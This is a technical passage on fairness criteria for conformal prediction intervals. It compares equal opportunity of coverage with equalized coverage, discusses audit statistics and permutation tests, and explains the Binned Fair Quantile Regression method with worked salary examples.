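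The differences between two groups' shares at each outcome, multiplied by the coverage there, must sum to zero for every pair of groups, and the common rate must be at least 1 − α. In the example, the differences between women and men are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and the sum is 0.180 − 0.095 − 0.085 = 0. For a continuous outcome, the sum becomes an integral. If coverage is equal across groups within each outcome bin, it is enough to sum over the bins, using the levels β in place of c(y).

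The differences in shares add up to zero because each group's shares add up to one. Raising coverage by the same amount at every outcome therefore leaves the gap in overall coverage unchanged. The gap depends on whether the well-covered outcomes are, on balance, more common in one group. With two outcomes, one group necessarily has a larger share of the better-covered one. With three, an advantage at one outcome can offset a disadvantage at another. In the example, women are less likely to be in the middle range, where coverage is best, but also less likely to be in the high range, where it is worst.

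Intervals can meet both criteria in a fairly natural way. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men. Of the women, 14% are in the lowest tenth of salaries and 6% in the highest, and for men the two figures are reversed. Extreme salaries are hard to predict, so suppose the intervals cover 70% of each sex in these two tenths and 95% of each sex elsewhere. Each sex has 20% of its members at the extremes, so coverage is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90% for both. The criteria conflict if the poor coverage is all at one end. With the earlier pattern of 45% in the lowest tenth and 95% elsewhere, overall coverage is 88% for women and 92% for men.

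Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, derived the general form of this condition for classifiers with k labels. They represent a classifier as a k-by-k matrix of the probability of each prediction given each true label. Demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together if and only if the matrix maps every group's vector of differences in label shares to zero. They consider this exceedingly rare in practice, because the population fixes the differences, while the matrix is a by-product of training and changes from run to run.

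Their pessimism doesn't carry over to coverage, for two reasons. First, a matrix with k rows has to satisfy up to k − 1 separate equations for each pair of groups, one for each prediction except the last. An interval either covers the outcome or doesn't, so coverage has to satisfy only one equation per pair. Second, a builder can choose the rates by setting the bin coverage levels.

Suppose a builder wants overall coverage of exactly 90% for both women and men. This gives two linear equations for the coverage levels in the salary bins. With two bins, and different shares of women and men in them, the only solution is 90% in both. With twenty bins there are still only two equations, so eighteen of the levels can in general vary, within limits. Coverage can vary with the outcome whenever there are more bins than groups.

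### The cost in width

Covering 90% of every group in every bin always satisfies both criteria. The theorem allows this solution because V is then independent of Y. The drawback is that the intervals are wide. On the *Adult* data, the method that aimed for 90% in every salary bin covered 90.5% of men and 90.5% of women, with intervals averaging about $160,000 wide. BFQR, the method of Wang and colleagues, can vary the levels between bins. It covered 91.0% of men and 89.6% of women with intervals about $92,000 wide.

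With two groups, requiring the weighted differences to sum to zero would add one linear constraint to their search for the levels that give the narrowest intervals. Equal levels always satisfy this constraint, so a builder can always meet both criteria, though the intervals may have to be wider. With only two outcomes and groups whose outcome shares differ, however, meeting both requires the same coverage at every outcome. The same is generally true when there are at least as many groups as bins. Wang and colleagues didn't test a constrained version, but it would probably have widened the intervals only slightly on these data, because the sexes' overall coverage rates differed by only 1.4 points without the constraint.

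The conflict was much larger in Wang and colleagues' simulation with three groups. The method with the smallest coverage gaps between groups within outcome bins (0.2 percentage points on average) had overall coverage of 94%, 71% and 95% in the three groups. An experiment like this can show that the methods tested missed one criterion or the other, but not that no method could meet both. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take such results as empirical confirmation of their theorem.

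The balance would also be approximate in practice, because a builder has to estimate each group's outcome shares from the calibration set, and coverage varies from one calibration set to another. For a large dataset, matching the overall rates to within about a percentage point is a reasonable aim.

### Which criterion suits which use

Equalized coverage suits cases where people read the intervals before anyone knows the outcome and where a miss does about equal harm at every outcome. The admissions office is one such case, and a forecast of how much medical care patients will use may be another. Equalized coverage makes the intervals comparably reliable across groups, but it doesn't guarantee fair decisions. In experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, equalizing coverage increased the disparities in people's decisions.

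EOC is preferable when misses at particular outcomes do most of the harm. For example, an office might estimate incomes to decide who gets a benefit. If its interval for a poor applicant lies above her true income, she may be refused support she is entitled to, and good coverage of well-paid women doesn't help her. The office should compare coverage for poor women with coverage for poor men, and also set a minimum coverage level for the lowest income bins.

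The size of the calibration set may determine the choice. With 500 women and 500 men, calibrating by sex keeps the guaranteed coverage rates within about 0.2 points of each other, as noted earlier. Calibrating by sex and twenty salary bins leaves about 25 people per cell, and the rates can then differ by up to 3.8 points. Five bins would reduce this to about 1 point, but equal coverage within such broad ranges is weaker evidence of equal coverage among people with the same salary. For a minority that makes up 5% of the data, even five bins leave only about ten people per cell, and equalized coverage may be all that the data can support.

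EOC has an advantage where the distribution of outcomes is likely to change. Suppose the share of low earners among the women in the two-outcome example rises from 60% to 70%, while the distribution of the model's inputs within each earnings group stays the same. Coverage remains 80% for low earners and 95% for high earners, so women and men with the same salary still have equal coverage. The women's overall rate, however, falls from 86.0% to 84.5%. A builder who had balanced the overall rates would have to recalibrate, and marginal coverage needs checking under either criterion.

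EOC also depends more on the recorded outcome than equalized coverage does. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that criteria like EOC use the outcome as a stand-in for merit, although it may itself reflect injustice. If an employer pays a woman $50,000 for work that earns a man $60,000, EOC compares her with men who earn $50,000, so the comparison doesn't account for her underpayment. Equalized coverage doesn't group people by salary, but its intervals still predict the salary she gets rather than the one she should get. Barocas and colleagues add that this concern applies to supervised learning in general, and that where people cannot agree on an adequate outcome to predict, the right response may be to stop using the model.

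## Measuring violations in test data

To check equal opportunity of coverage, an auditor needs the group A, the true outcome Y and the coverage indicator V for each person in a test set. The test set must not overlap with the training or calibration data, where coverage can look better than it will be for new people. A gap in coverage between groups is hard to interpret because it may come from chance or wide outcome bins as well as from unfair intervals.

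### The mean maximum coverage gap

The main measure that Wang and colleagues use takes four steps.

1. Sort the test set by true outcome and cut it into bins with equal numbers of people.
2. Compute coverage in each cell.
3. In each bin, subtract the lowest group's coverage from the highest group's.
4. Average these gaps over the bins.

The result is the mean maximum coverage gap. The maximum is taken across groups, so with only women and men it is the average size of the gap between them. Wang and colleagues use 20 bins, so a gap of 20 points in one bin and none in the others averages to 1 point. An auditor should therefore also check the gap in each bin. Marginal coverage, the other half of the criterion, needs a separate check.

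### The T statistic

Wang and colleagues also report a statistic called T, which measures how far V and A are from independence in each bin. If they were independent, the share of people in a bin who are women with V = 1 would equal the share who are women times the share with V = 1. The same would hold for every other combination of V and A. The squared distance from independence in bin m is

D<sub>m</sub> = Σ<sub>v,a</sub> [P(V = v, A = a) − P(V = v) P(A = a)]²,

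where all probabilities refer to people in that bin. T multiplies an estimate of D<sub>m</sub> by the number of people in the bin and sums over bins.

If a bin contains 100 women and 100 men, and the intervals cover 85% of the women and 95% of the men, then women with V = 1 make up 42.5% of the bin, whereas independence would require 0.5 × 90% = 45%. The other three combinations of sex and V are also off by 2.5 points, so D<sub>m</sub> = 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025, and the bin adds 200 × 0.0025 = 0.5 to T.

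With two groups, D<sub>m</sub> equals 4[w(1 − w)Δ]², where w is the women's share of the bin and Δ is the coverage gap. T therefore behaves differently from the mean gap in three respects:

- A single gap of 10 points counts as much as four gaps of 5 points, because T squares them.
- If one group makes up 5% of a bin, a given gap counts about 28 times less than in an evenly split bin of the same size.
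- Doubling the test set doubles T for the same gaps, so values from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable.

Inserting the observed shares into the formula would overstate D<sub>m</sub>, because squaring makes chance differences positive. In a bin of 100 women and 100 men who all have a 90% chance of coverage, this bias would add about 0.09 to T on average. The estimate in T corrects for the bias and averages zero under independence, so it is sometimes negative.

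*Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) introduced T, building on an estimator for discrete data by Canonne and colleagues. Its version of T averages over all sets of four people in a bin. Wang and colleagues found this too slow and substituted a related distance that needs only pairs of people. They compute it on random subsamples, so they advise repeating the calculation, for example ten times. They also ignore a constant factor in the distance. Their values of T can be used to rank methods on the same data but mean little on their own.

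### What the lemma guarantees

Wang and colleagues justify T with a lemma adapted from Neykov and colleagues. It concerns the total variation distance ε between the true distribution of V, A and Y and the nearest distribution in which V is independent of A given Y. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. Let n be the number of people in the test set and d the number of bins. The lemma has two parts:

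- If the independence condition holds, the expected value of T is at most nL²/d².
- If the distance is ε, the expected value of T is at least Z(ε − 3L/d)², where Z doesn't depend on ε. This is informative only when ε exceeds 3L/d.

The smoothness constant L comes from the lemma's assumption that the joint distribution of A and V changes by at most L|y − y′| between people with outcomes y and y′. The groups' shares and their coverage must therefore change gradually with salary. Calibrating each outcome bin separately can break this assumption, because coverage may jump at the edge of a bin.

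Shah and Peters proved that if a test keeps its false-alarm rate low for every continuous distribution, it can't detect any violation better than chance. Neykov and colleagues give a new proof of this theorem. An auditor therefore has to assume that people with similar salaries are comparable.

The recommended number of bins, d, is n<sup>2/5</sup> rounded up, which gives 21 bins for 2,000 people and 40 for 10,000. Wide bins can raise the expected value of T by up to nL²/d² even when EOC holds. Using more bins reduces this error but increases the random variation in T, which grows roughly with the square root of d. The two errors grow at the same rate when d is proportional to n<sup>2/5</sup>. Wang and colleagues report d = 100 for their simulated data, which is the rule's value for all 100,000 simulated people, but the test set has only 20,000, for which the rule gives 53.

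The lemma's proof also doesn't cover the bins that Wang and colleagues use. It requires each bin to be at most 1/d wide on a scale from 0 to 1, and Neykov and colleagues cut the outcome range into intervals of equal length. Wang and colleagues put equal numbers of people in each bin, so the top salary bin can be very wide. Replacing each salary with its percentile rank would fix this if coverage and group shares change smoothly with rank.

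Even so, the lemma is little help in judging a particular value of T, because L is unknown. With 2,000 people, 21 bins and L = 1, the expected value of T could be as high as 4.5 under perfect EOC. The lower bound would be uninformative for distances below 0.14, and with two groups, even a distance of 0.14 requires coverage gaps that average at least 28 percentage points. The lemma supports using T to compare methods, but an auditor who wants to know whether a value is too large needs a significance test.

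### Gaps from sampling noise

Suppose a bin contains 100 women and 100 men, and the true coverage is 90% for both. The observed coverage in each group has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, and the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A normally distributed difference with mean zero has an average absolute value of about 0.8 standard deviations, so the observed gap averages about 3.4 points even though the true gap is zero.

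Averaging over bins makes this figure more stable but no smaller, because each gap counts as positive whichever group has higher coverage. With 20 such bins, the mean maximum coverage gap would usually be between about 2.3 and 4.5 points even if EOC held perfectly. Averaging over many random splits of the data, as Wang and colleagues do, doesn't remove the noise either.

The noise depends on the coverage level, the number of groups and the cell sizes. At 60% coverage, the average gap from chance rises to 5.5 points with the same cell sizes. With three groups of 100 people at 90% coverage, the largest gap averages about 5.1 points, because the highest and lowest of three rates are usually further apart than two rates are. If a bin of 200 includes only ten people from a minority group, the average is between 7 and 8 points. Auditors therefore shouldn't compare mean gaps from datasets with different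 cell sizes or numbers of groups unless they account for noise.

### Gaps from coarse bins

Wide bins can create a gap even with unlimited data. Suppose coverage is 95% in the lower half of a salary bin and 75% in the upper half, for women and men alike. If 70% of the women in the bin but only 40% of the men are in the lower half, coverage in the whole bin is

- women: 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 75% = 89%
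- men: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%.

The measured gap is 6 points even though EOC holds. It equals the 30-point difference in the groups' shares times the 20-point difference in coverage. Neykov and colleagues had to allow for the same effect when they analysed T.

Coarse bins can also hide a violation. If the women's coverage were 6 points lower in each half, at 89% and 69%, their coverage in the whole bin would be 83%. The measured gap would then be zero, even though women had lower coverage than men with similar salaries.

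If coverage and group shares change steadily with salary, halving a bin's width halves both differences and cuts this error to a quarter. But it also halves the number of people per cell, which increases the noise by about 40%. The table shows the combined effect for 2,000 women and 2,000 men with coverage of about 90%, assuming that with five bins, bin width alone would produce a 6-point gap in each.

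| Bins | People per cell | Average gap from noise alone | Gap from coarse bins alone | Expected mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 50 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

EOC holds in every row, so an auditor who treated the mean gap as a direct measure of unfairness would be wrong every time. Repeating the audit with different numbers of bins helps to identify the source of the gap. If the mean gap rises by about 40% each time the number of bins doubles, it is probably noise, but if it falls sharply, it probably came from coarse bins.

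### Shuffling group labels within bins

A permutation test compares the observed statistic with what chance would produce. The auditor keeps everyone's outcome and coverage indicator, randomly shuffles the group labels among the people in each bin, and recomputes the mean gap or T. Shuffling preserves the number of women and men in each bin but breaks any link between sex and coverage there. After K shuffles, usually a thousand or so, the p-value is

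p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one) / (K + 1).

The average over the shuffles also estimates the noise. If the observed mean gap is 3.6 points and the shuffled datasets average 3.4, there is little sign of a violation.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) analyse this procedure in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. The procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level when the outcome takes a limited number of values and each has its own bin. For continuous outcomes, coarse bins can cause false alarms, and a larger test set makes these more likely. The spurious 6-point gap above is 1.2 standard errors with 100 people per cell, which would often pass as noise, but almost four standard errors with 1,000 per cell.

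To fix this, they compute the statistic in wide bins and shuffle labels within narrow ones. In the 6-point example, the auditor would shuffle labels separately in the lower and upper halves of the bin. Because 70% of the women would still be in the lower half, the shuffled data would also show a gap of about 6 points, and the observed gap would no longer look unusual.

Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, extend the theory to bins chosen from the data. The auditor may look at the outcomes when choosing them, which allows bins with equal numbers of people, but not at A or V. For two groups, their bound on the increase in the false-alarm rate is

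4 Σ<sub>k</sub> (m<sub>k</sub> − 1) × (largest difference in group shares within bin k) × (largest difference in coverage within bin k),

where m<sub>k</sub> is the number of people in bin k. Because the differences are multiplied, the test is valid if either the women's share or the coverage is constant within each bin.

Bins can be as small as two people with neighbouring salaries. Suppose the women's share changes steadily by 50 percentage points across 4,000 people sorted by salary, and coverage changes steadily by 20. With pairs, the bound is about 0.00005. With 20 bins of 200 people, it is about 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. But the bound is very loose, because the actual gap with those 20 bins would be only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

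### Drawing artificial group labels

*Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) presents what it describes as the first formal test of equalized odds. The test, which doesn't require outcome bins, gives each person an artificial group label, drawn at random according to each group's estimated share of the people with that outcome. If 35% of people who earn $50,000 are women, everyone who earns $50,000 gets the label "woman" with probability 0.35, whatever the model predicted for them. These "fair dummies" satisfy equalized odds by construction.

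Romano, Bates and Candès compare the real labels with the dummies by training a neural network on part of the test data to estimate the original model's prediction from a person's group and true outcome. If this network is more accurate on the remaining data with the real labels than with nearly all sets of dummies, the group must carry information about the prediction beyond what the outcome explains. In a simulation where 90% of people belonged to one group, ordinary linear regression gave a p-value of 0.001. A version trained to satisfy equalized odds gave 0.452, which is no evidence of a violation.

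Replacing the prediction with V turns this into a test of EOC's independence condition. The test's validity depends on an accurate estimate of how group shares vary with the outcome, and errors in that estimate can cause false alarms, as coarse bins can. Because the estimate doesn't involve coverage, an auditor can also use the training data, which may be several times larger than the test set.

### The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

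The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test needs only the counts in each cell and no simulation. Suppose a bin has N people, of whom W are women and C have V = 1. If coverage doesn't depend on sex, the expected number of women with V = 1 is E = WC/N, with variance

W(N − W)C(N − C) / [N²(N − 1)].

The auditor subtracts E from the observed number in each bin, adds up the differences, squares the total and divides it by the sum of the variances. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

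This test is good at detecting a small gap that favours the same group in every bin. If women's coverage were 2 points lower in all 20 bins, with 100 people per cell, the test statistic would typically be about 4.4. The mean gap would rise only from 3.4 to about 3.8 points, well within its normal variation.

The test's weakness is that positive and negative differences cancel in the total. The software company SAS cautions in *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Statistics* that the test has low power when the association runs in opposite directions in different strata. This is a serious limitation for EOC because the coverage gap in the *Adult* data changed direction between low and high earners. The mean gap and T don't have this weakness, because neither depends on the gap's direction.

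Testing each bin separately avoids the cancellation but raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which is 64% for 20 independent tests at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) applies it to equalized odds, testing each of two comparisons at the 0.025 level. For 20 bins the level would be 0.0025, and with 100 people per cell at 90% coverage, only gaps above about 13 percentage points would be significant.

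### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 test cases and a coverage target of 90%. Each of five salary bins contains 200 women and 200 men. The counts are invented, and T uses the same five bins to keep the arithmetic short.

| Salary bin | Women with V = 1 | Men with V = 1 | Gap, women minus men | Average gap from noise | Contribution to T, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 160 (80%) | 178 (89%) | −9 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
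| Second | 182 (91%) | 186 (93%) | −2 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 190 (95%) | 188 (94%) | +1 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 188 (94%) | 184 (92%) | +2 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Highest | 180 (90%) | 164 (82%) | +8 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| All | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) | mean size 4.4 | mean 2.3 | total 1.54 |

Marginal coverage is exactly on target, and equalized coverage also holds. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is zero because the number of women with V = 1 equals its expected value, 900. An auditor who used only this test would find no evidence of a violation.

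The mean gap of 4.4 points is nearly twice what noise would produce. Between 1% and 2% of shuffles would give a value at least as large, so the result is significant at the 5% level. Correcting for noise lowers T from 1.54 to about 1.1, almost all of which comes from the lowest and highest bins. Tested separately, these two bins have p-values of about 0.013 and 0.021. Neither meets the Bonferroni level of 0.01 for five tests, so the evidence for a violation in at least one bin is stronger than the evidence for either bin alone.

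The remaining alternative explanation is that the bins are too coarse. Suppose that 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the lowest bin are in its lower half, and that coverage for both sexes together is 81% in the lower half and 88% in the upper half. The difference in salaries would then account for 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 points of the 9-point gap, leaving 7.6 points unexplained. Shuffling within each half of every bin would adjust the whole audit in the same way.

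A significant result applies to the intervals the auditor tested, not necessarily to the method that produced them. If a method calibrates each cell with 125 people at a 90% target, random variation in the calibration sample alone makes two groups' true coverage rates differ by about 3 points on average. To judge the method, the auditor would have to repeat the calibration with new data.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval in the lowest bin is about 2 to 16 points. A small audit can easily miss a violation. With coverage near 90%, an auditor needs about 560 people in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points in a single bin chosen in advance.

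## Building intervals with a separate threshold for each group and outcome range

Covering women and men equally often within an outcome bin usually requires a different threshold for each sex, because the model's errors differ between them. Wang and colleagues plotted the conformity scores of men and women in three of the salary bins of the *Adult* data, and the same coverage rate corresponded to clearly different scores for the two sexes. The natural solution is a separate threshold for each combination of sex and salary bin. These thresholds are easy to compute because the calibration set records everyone's salary. But a new applicant's threshold depends on her salary bin, which is unknown because her salary is what the interval has to predict.

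Choosing a person's bin by her predicted salary can give her the wrong threshold. Suppose the model predicts $40,000 for a woman who earns $18,000. She would get the threshold for women with mid-range salaries, for whom the model is fairly accurate, instead of the one for low-earning women, for whom it is not. The people whose salaries the model gets most wrong are also the most likely to end up in the wrong bin. Wang and colleagues reject this method because predictions can be biased when outcomes have skewed distributions that differ between groups.

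### Testing each candidate salary in its own bin

Binned Fair Quantile Regression (BFQR) tests every possible salary against the threshold that would apply if that salary were the true one, without assigning the new person to a bin. The procedure has six steps.

1. Fit a quantile regression model on the training set, which gives each person a base interval.
2. Compute the quantile score S for everyone in the calibration set.
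3. Cut the outcome range into M bins with equal numbers of people, and choose a coverage level β for each bin.
4. In each cell, take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where n is the number of people in the cell and k is (n + 1)β rounded up.
5. For a new person, go through the bins one at a time. In each bin, keep the outcomes whose score is at most the threshold for that bin and the person's group.
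6. Join the pieces that remain.

Step 5 amounts to widening the base interval by the cell's threshold and keeping only the part that lies inside the bin. If q<sub>a,m</sub> is the threshold for group a in bin B<sub>m</sub>, that part is

B<sub>m</sub> ∩ [lower − q<sub>a,m</sub>, upper + q<sub>a,m</sub>].

Suppose a woman and a man both have a base interval from 30 to 50 thousand dollars, and the salary bins are [0, 20), [20, 45) and [45, 100]. A round bracket means the bin excludes that endpoint. The thresholds are invented.

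| Salary bin | Threshold, women | Widened interval | Part kept | Threshold, men | Widened interval | Part kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 20) | 12 | 18 to 62 | [18, 20) | 6 | 24 to 56 | none |
| [20, 45) | 3 | 27 to 53 | [27, 45) | 4 | 26 to 54 | [26, 45) |
| [45, 100] | 8 | 22 to 58 | [45, 58] | 15 | 15 to 65 | [45, 65] |

The woman's pieces combine into [18, 20) and [27, 58], and the man's into the single interval [26, 65]. The threshold of 12 for low-earning women affects this woman's interval whatever she earns, because the procedure can't rule out that she is one of them. A large threshold in one bin can therefore widen the intervals of people in every bin.

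Wang and colleagues' bins span the smallest to the largest outcome. The outermost bins should extend to cover every possible outcome, because no interval could include a salary outside all the bins.

### Disjoint pieces and filled gaps

The woman's result includes 19 but not 21, although 21 is closer to her base interval, because the two salaries fall in ranges with different thresholds. The base intervals often miss by as much as 11 for women who earn less than 20, so a salary of 19 remains plausible. A salary of 21 would be a miss of 9, and it is excluded because the intervals seldom miss by more than 3 for women who earn between 20 and 45.

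Wang and colleagues say that predicting separate ranges makes little sense in some applications, such as scoring, and they also test a version that fills the gaps. Filling the gap changes the woman's interval to [18, 58] and increases its total width from 33 to 40.

Filling a gap only adds salaries, so it can't reduce coverage, but it can make coverage unequal between groups. The woman's gap is in the middle bin, where the man has none. If this pattern is common, filling gaps will raise coverage in the middle bin more for women than for men.

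In Wang and colleagues' tests, filling the gaps slightly reduced the average difference in coverage. The target coverage was 90%, and each figure is an average over 100 random splits. The health data come from the survey of health-service use described earlier.

| Dataset | Mean maximum coverage gap, disjoint / filled | Marginal coverage, disjoint / filled | Average width, disjoint / filled |
|---|---|---|---|
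| Simulated | 3.82 / 3.15 points | 90.0% / 91.7% | 15.96 / 16.24 |
| *Adult* | 3.05 / 2.90 points | 90.3% / 91.1% | $91,970 / $93,689 |
| Health use | 3.99 / 3.04 points | 91.1% / 92.3% | 23.11 / 23.95 |

Their explanation is that a filled interval depends mainly on the thresholds in the first and last bins it reaches, so it has less random variation. Filling made the intervals between 2% and 4% wider.

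Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, developed the same candidate-by-candidate test for outcome bins without groups. In their simulation with four bins and a 90% target, the disjoint version covered 90% of people in every bin, while filling the gaps raised coverage in the third bin to 95%. They warn that more bins produce more disjoint intervals and, if the gaps are filled, more coverage above the target.

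### The guarantee for each cell

BFQR guarantees that coverage in each cell is between β and β + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of people from the calibration set in that cell. The proof has three steps, which we can follow for a new woman whose true salary is in the middle bin.

First, her interval contains her true salary exactly when that salary passes the test in the middle bin. The bins don't overlap, so the pieces from the other bins don't affect whether her true salary is included. V is therefore 1 if her score is at most the threshold for women in the middle bin, and 0 otherwise.

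Second, if her score and the n calibration scores in that cell are exchangeable and have no ties, she passes with probability k/(n + 1), by the same rank argument as in split conformal prediction.

Third, k is (n + 1)β rounded up, so it is at least (n + 1)β and less than (n + 1)β + 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives

β ≤ k/(n + 1) < β + 1/(n + 1).

The same argument works for men with their own n. Because β is the same for both sexes, their average coverage rates can differ by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the smaller cell. Rounding alone can produce a gap almost this large. At β = 95%, a cell of 38 women has an average coverage of 38/39, or 97.4%, while a cell of 39 men has 38/40, or exactly 95%.

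Marginal coverage follows by adding up the cells. If each bin contains a share 1/M of the population, then

P(V = 1) ≥ (β<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>M</sub>)/M,

so the builder only has to choose levels that average 1 − α.

The 1/(n + 1) bound applies to coverage rates averaged over all possible calibration sets. The gap from any one calibration set is usually larger, so Wang and colleagues make too strong a claim when they describe 1/(n + 1) as a bound on the expected coverage gap.

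### Exact outcomes, unknown groups and changed populations

The guarantee applies to a bin as a whole, so coverage may be uneven inside it. Randahl and colleagues show this in simulated data with many small outcomes and a few very large ones. With two bins split at the median, each had 90% coverage, but in the upper bin the intervals covered 100% of the outcomes in the lower half and only 80% of those in the upper half.

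Men and women can have equal coverage in a salary bin but unequal coverage at a given salary within it. Suppose errors grow with salary, and most women in the bin are near its lower edge while most men are near its upper edge. The women's threshold is then too small for the few women near the upper edge, who have lower coverage than men with the same salaries.

BFQR also requires knowing the new person's group. If an applicant leaves the question about sex blank, the builder could apply the larger of the two thresholds in every bin. Coverage then stays at β or above for both sexes but is no longer equal.

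*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) describes a more refined approach, in which the threshold depends on both the person's features and the candidate outcome. For each candidate salary, a second model estimates the probability that someone with those features and that salary is a woman. The threshold is a sum of coefficients, one for each group, weighted by these probabilities. If the coefficients in the middle bin were 3 for women and 4 for men, and the probability of being a woman were 70%, the threshold would be 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. A quantile regression on the calibration scores fits all the coefficients at once, so groups may overlap, as women and older people do.

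Bairaktari and colleagues tested the method on income data from 31 US states, with the state hidden at prediction time. On average, coverage by state was closer to the target than with ordinary split conformal prediction or with the largest threshold of any state. They calibrated on 4,000 people per state, far more than most cells would contain. Their theorem assumes that the group probabilities are known exactly, and its error bound grows as a group's share of the population shrinks.

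The guarantee for each cell still holds if the shares of low and high earners change, although marginal coverage may change. If wages rise and the model begins to underestimate salaries, the scores change and the guarantee fails in every affected cell. Randahl and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in forecasts of conflict deaths. When they split the data by date instead of at random, coverage was close to the target but slightly low in the tails.

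### How many people a cell needs

A cell with n people in the calibration set has an infinite threshold when (n + 1)β is greater than n. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) state this rule for split conformal prediction in general in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*. At a level of β = 95%, a cell therefore needs at least 19 people for a finite threshold. If only 15 of the women in the calibration set earn between 45 and 100 thousand, every woman's interval will contain that whole range, even if the model predicts a salary of 15 thousand for her.

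With 19 people, the threshold is finite but unreliable. It is the largest of the 19 scores, and in about one calibration set in twenty, the true coverage will be below 86%. The last column of the table gives the calibration sample size at which chance variation in that sample alone would make two groups' coverage in a bin differ by 2 percentage points on average.

| Bin coverage level (β) | Fewest people per cell for a finite threshold | People per cell for an average gap of 2 points |
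|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 670 |
| 80% | 4 | 510 |
| 90% | 9 | 290 |
| 95% | 19 | 150 |

A coverage level further above 50% requires more people to set any threshold, but the resulting coverage rate varies less from one calibration set to another.

### Choosing the bins

With a fixed calibration set, more bins mean fewer people per cell. Wang and colleagues tested 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 bins on simulated data and found that coverage was closest to equal with 10. A single bin reduces the method to ordinary calibration by group, which ignores the outcome, while 50 bins make the thresholds noisy. The calibration set had about 20,000 people, and the smallest of the three groups made up 10% of them, so that group had about 200 people per cell with 10 bins and about 40 with 50. A dataset a tenth of the size would probably do best with fewer than 10 bins.

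Randahl and colleagues advise against using as many bins as the data can support. They hold every bin to the same coverage level, so each additional bin tends to widen the intervals. They recommend starting from the ranges of the outcome that matter to the user, which needn't contain equal numbers of people. It would make sense for a benefits office to put a bin edge at the income limit for the benefit, so that people on either side of it are in different bins.

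When the bin edges come from the calibration data, as they do in BFQR, the exchangeability assumption no longer holds exactly. In *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression*, Toccaceli (2026) notes the same problem for bins on a feature whose edges depend on the outcomes, and calls the violation mild and less severe for larger bins. Taking the edges from the training set avoids the problem without any drawback.

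### How the search for narrow intervals works

The guarantee holds for any levels that the builder fixes in advance. BFQR chooses the ones that make the intervals narrow. In symbols, it looks for the levels β<sub>1</sub>, …, β<sub>M</sub> that

minimize the average width, subject to (β<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>M</sub>)/M = 1 − α and 0 ≤ β<sub>m</sub> ≤ 1.

Raising coverage by one percentage point widens the intervals more in some bins than in others, so letting coverage vary across bins can make the intervals narrower overall. Wang and colleagues point out that raising a bin from 98% to 99% may require a much larger threshold, while going from 50% to 51% requires only a slightly larger one.

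The search starts from pooled calibration. It applies a single threshold to everyone, computes the coverage in each bin and takes these rates as the starting levels. It then makes a series of small exchanges:

1. For each bin, estimate how much the average width would rise if β went up by a small step, and how much it would fall if β went down by the same step.
2. Find the bin where an increase costs least and the bin where a decrease saves most.
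3. Move one step of coverage from the second bin to the first.
4. Repeat until the saving no longer exceeds the cost by more than a margin for estimation error.

The effect on width depends on how far the thresholds move and on how many people's intervals end in the bin. During the search, the algorithm treats intervals as if their gaps were filled, so a bin that lies wholly inside someone's interval doesn't affect its width. Suppose that lowering coverage in the top bin by one point reduces the thresholds there by $6,000, and that 40% of people have an interval that ends in that bin. The average interval becomes 0.4 × $6,000 = $2,400 narrower. If raising coverage in a middle bin by one point increases its thresholds by $500, and 70% of people have an interval that ends there, the average interval becomes 0.7 × $500 = $350 wider. Together, the two changes make the average interval $2,050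 narrower and leave marginal coverage unchanged. As the exchanges continue, the reductions in width usually shrink and the increases grow until they are about equal.

Average width isn't a smooth or convex function of the levels, so the search may stop at a good solution that isn't the best. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the search still produced slightly narrower intervals than two standard methods for non-smooth problems, with an average width of 15.96 compared with 16.15 and 16.16. It took 34 seconds, compared with about 78. Bayesian optimization took 806 seconds and produced wider intervals with an average coverage of only 88.2%.

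The simplest alternative is to skip the search and set β = 1 − α in every bin. This comes close to meeting both EOC and equalized coverage, and the levels don't depend on the data, but how much it widens the intervals varies greatly. On the health data, a method with one level for all bins gave intervals about seven times as wide as BFQR's (161 against 23), although it pooled the groups, so it wasn't exactly BFQR with equal levels. Randahl and colleagues, who also use one level, describe their intervals as only slightly wider than those of standard conformal prediction. A builder can compute both versions on their own data before choosing one.

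### Who loses coverage, and how to set a floor

The search lowers coverage for people whose outcomes require much wider intervals to cover, often those with unusually high or low salaries. Coverage for the poorest may also be low from the start, because pooled calibration probably covers them no better than calibration by sex did in the *Adult* data. The search will not correct this unless their coverage can be raised without widening the intervals much.

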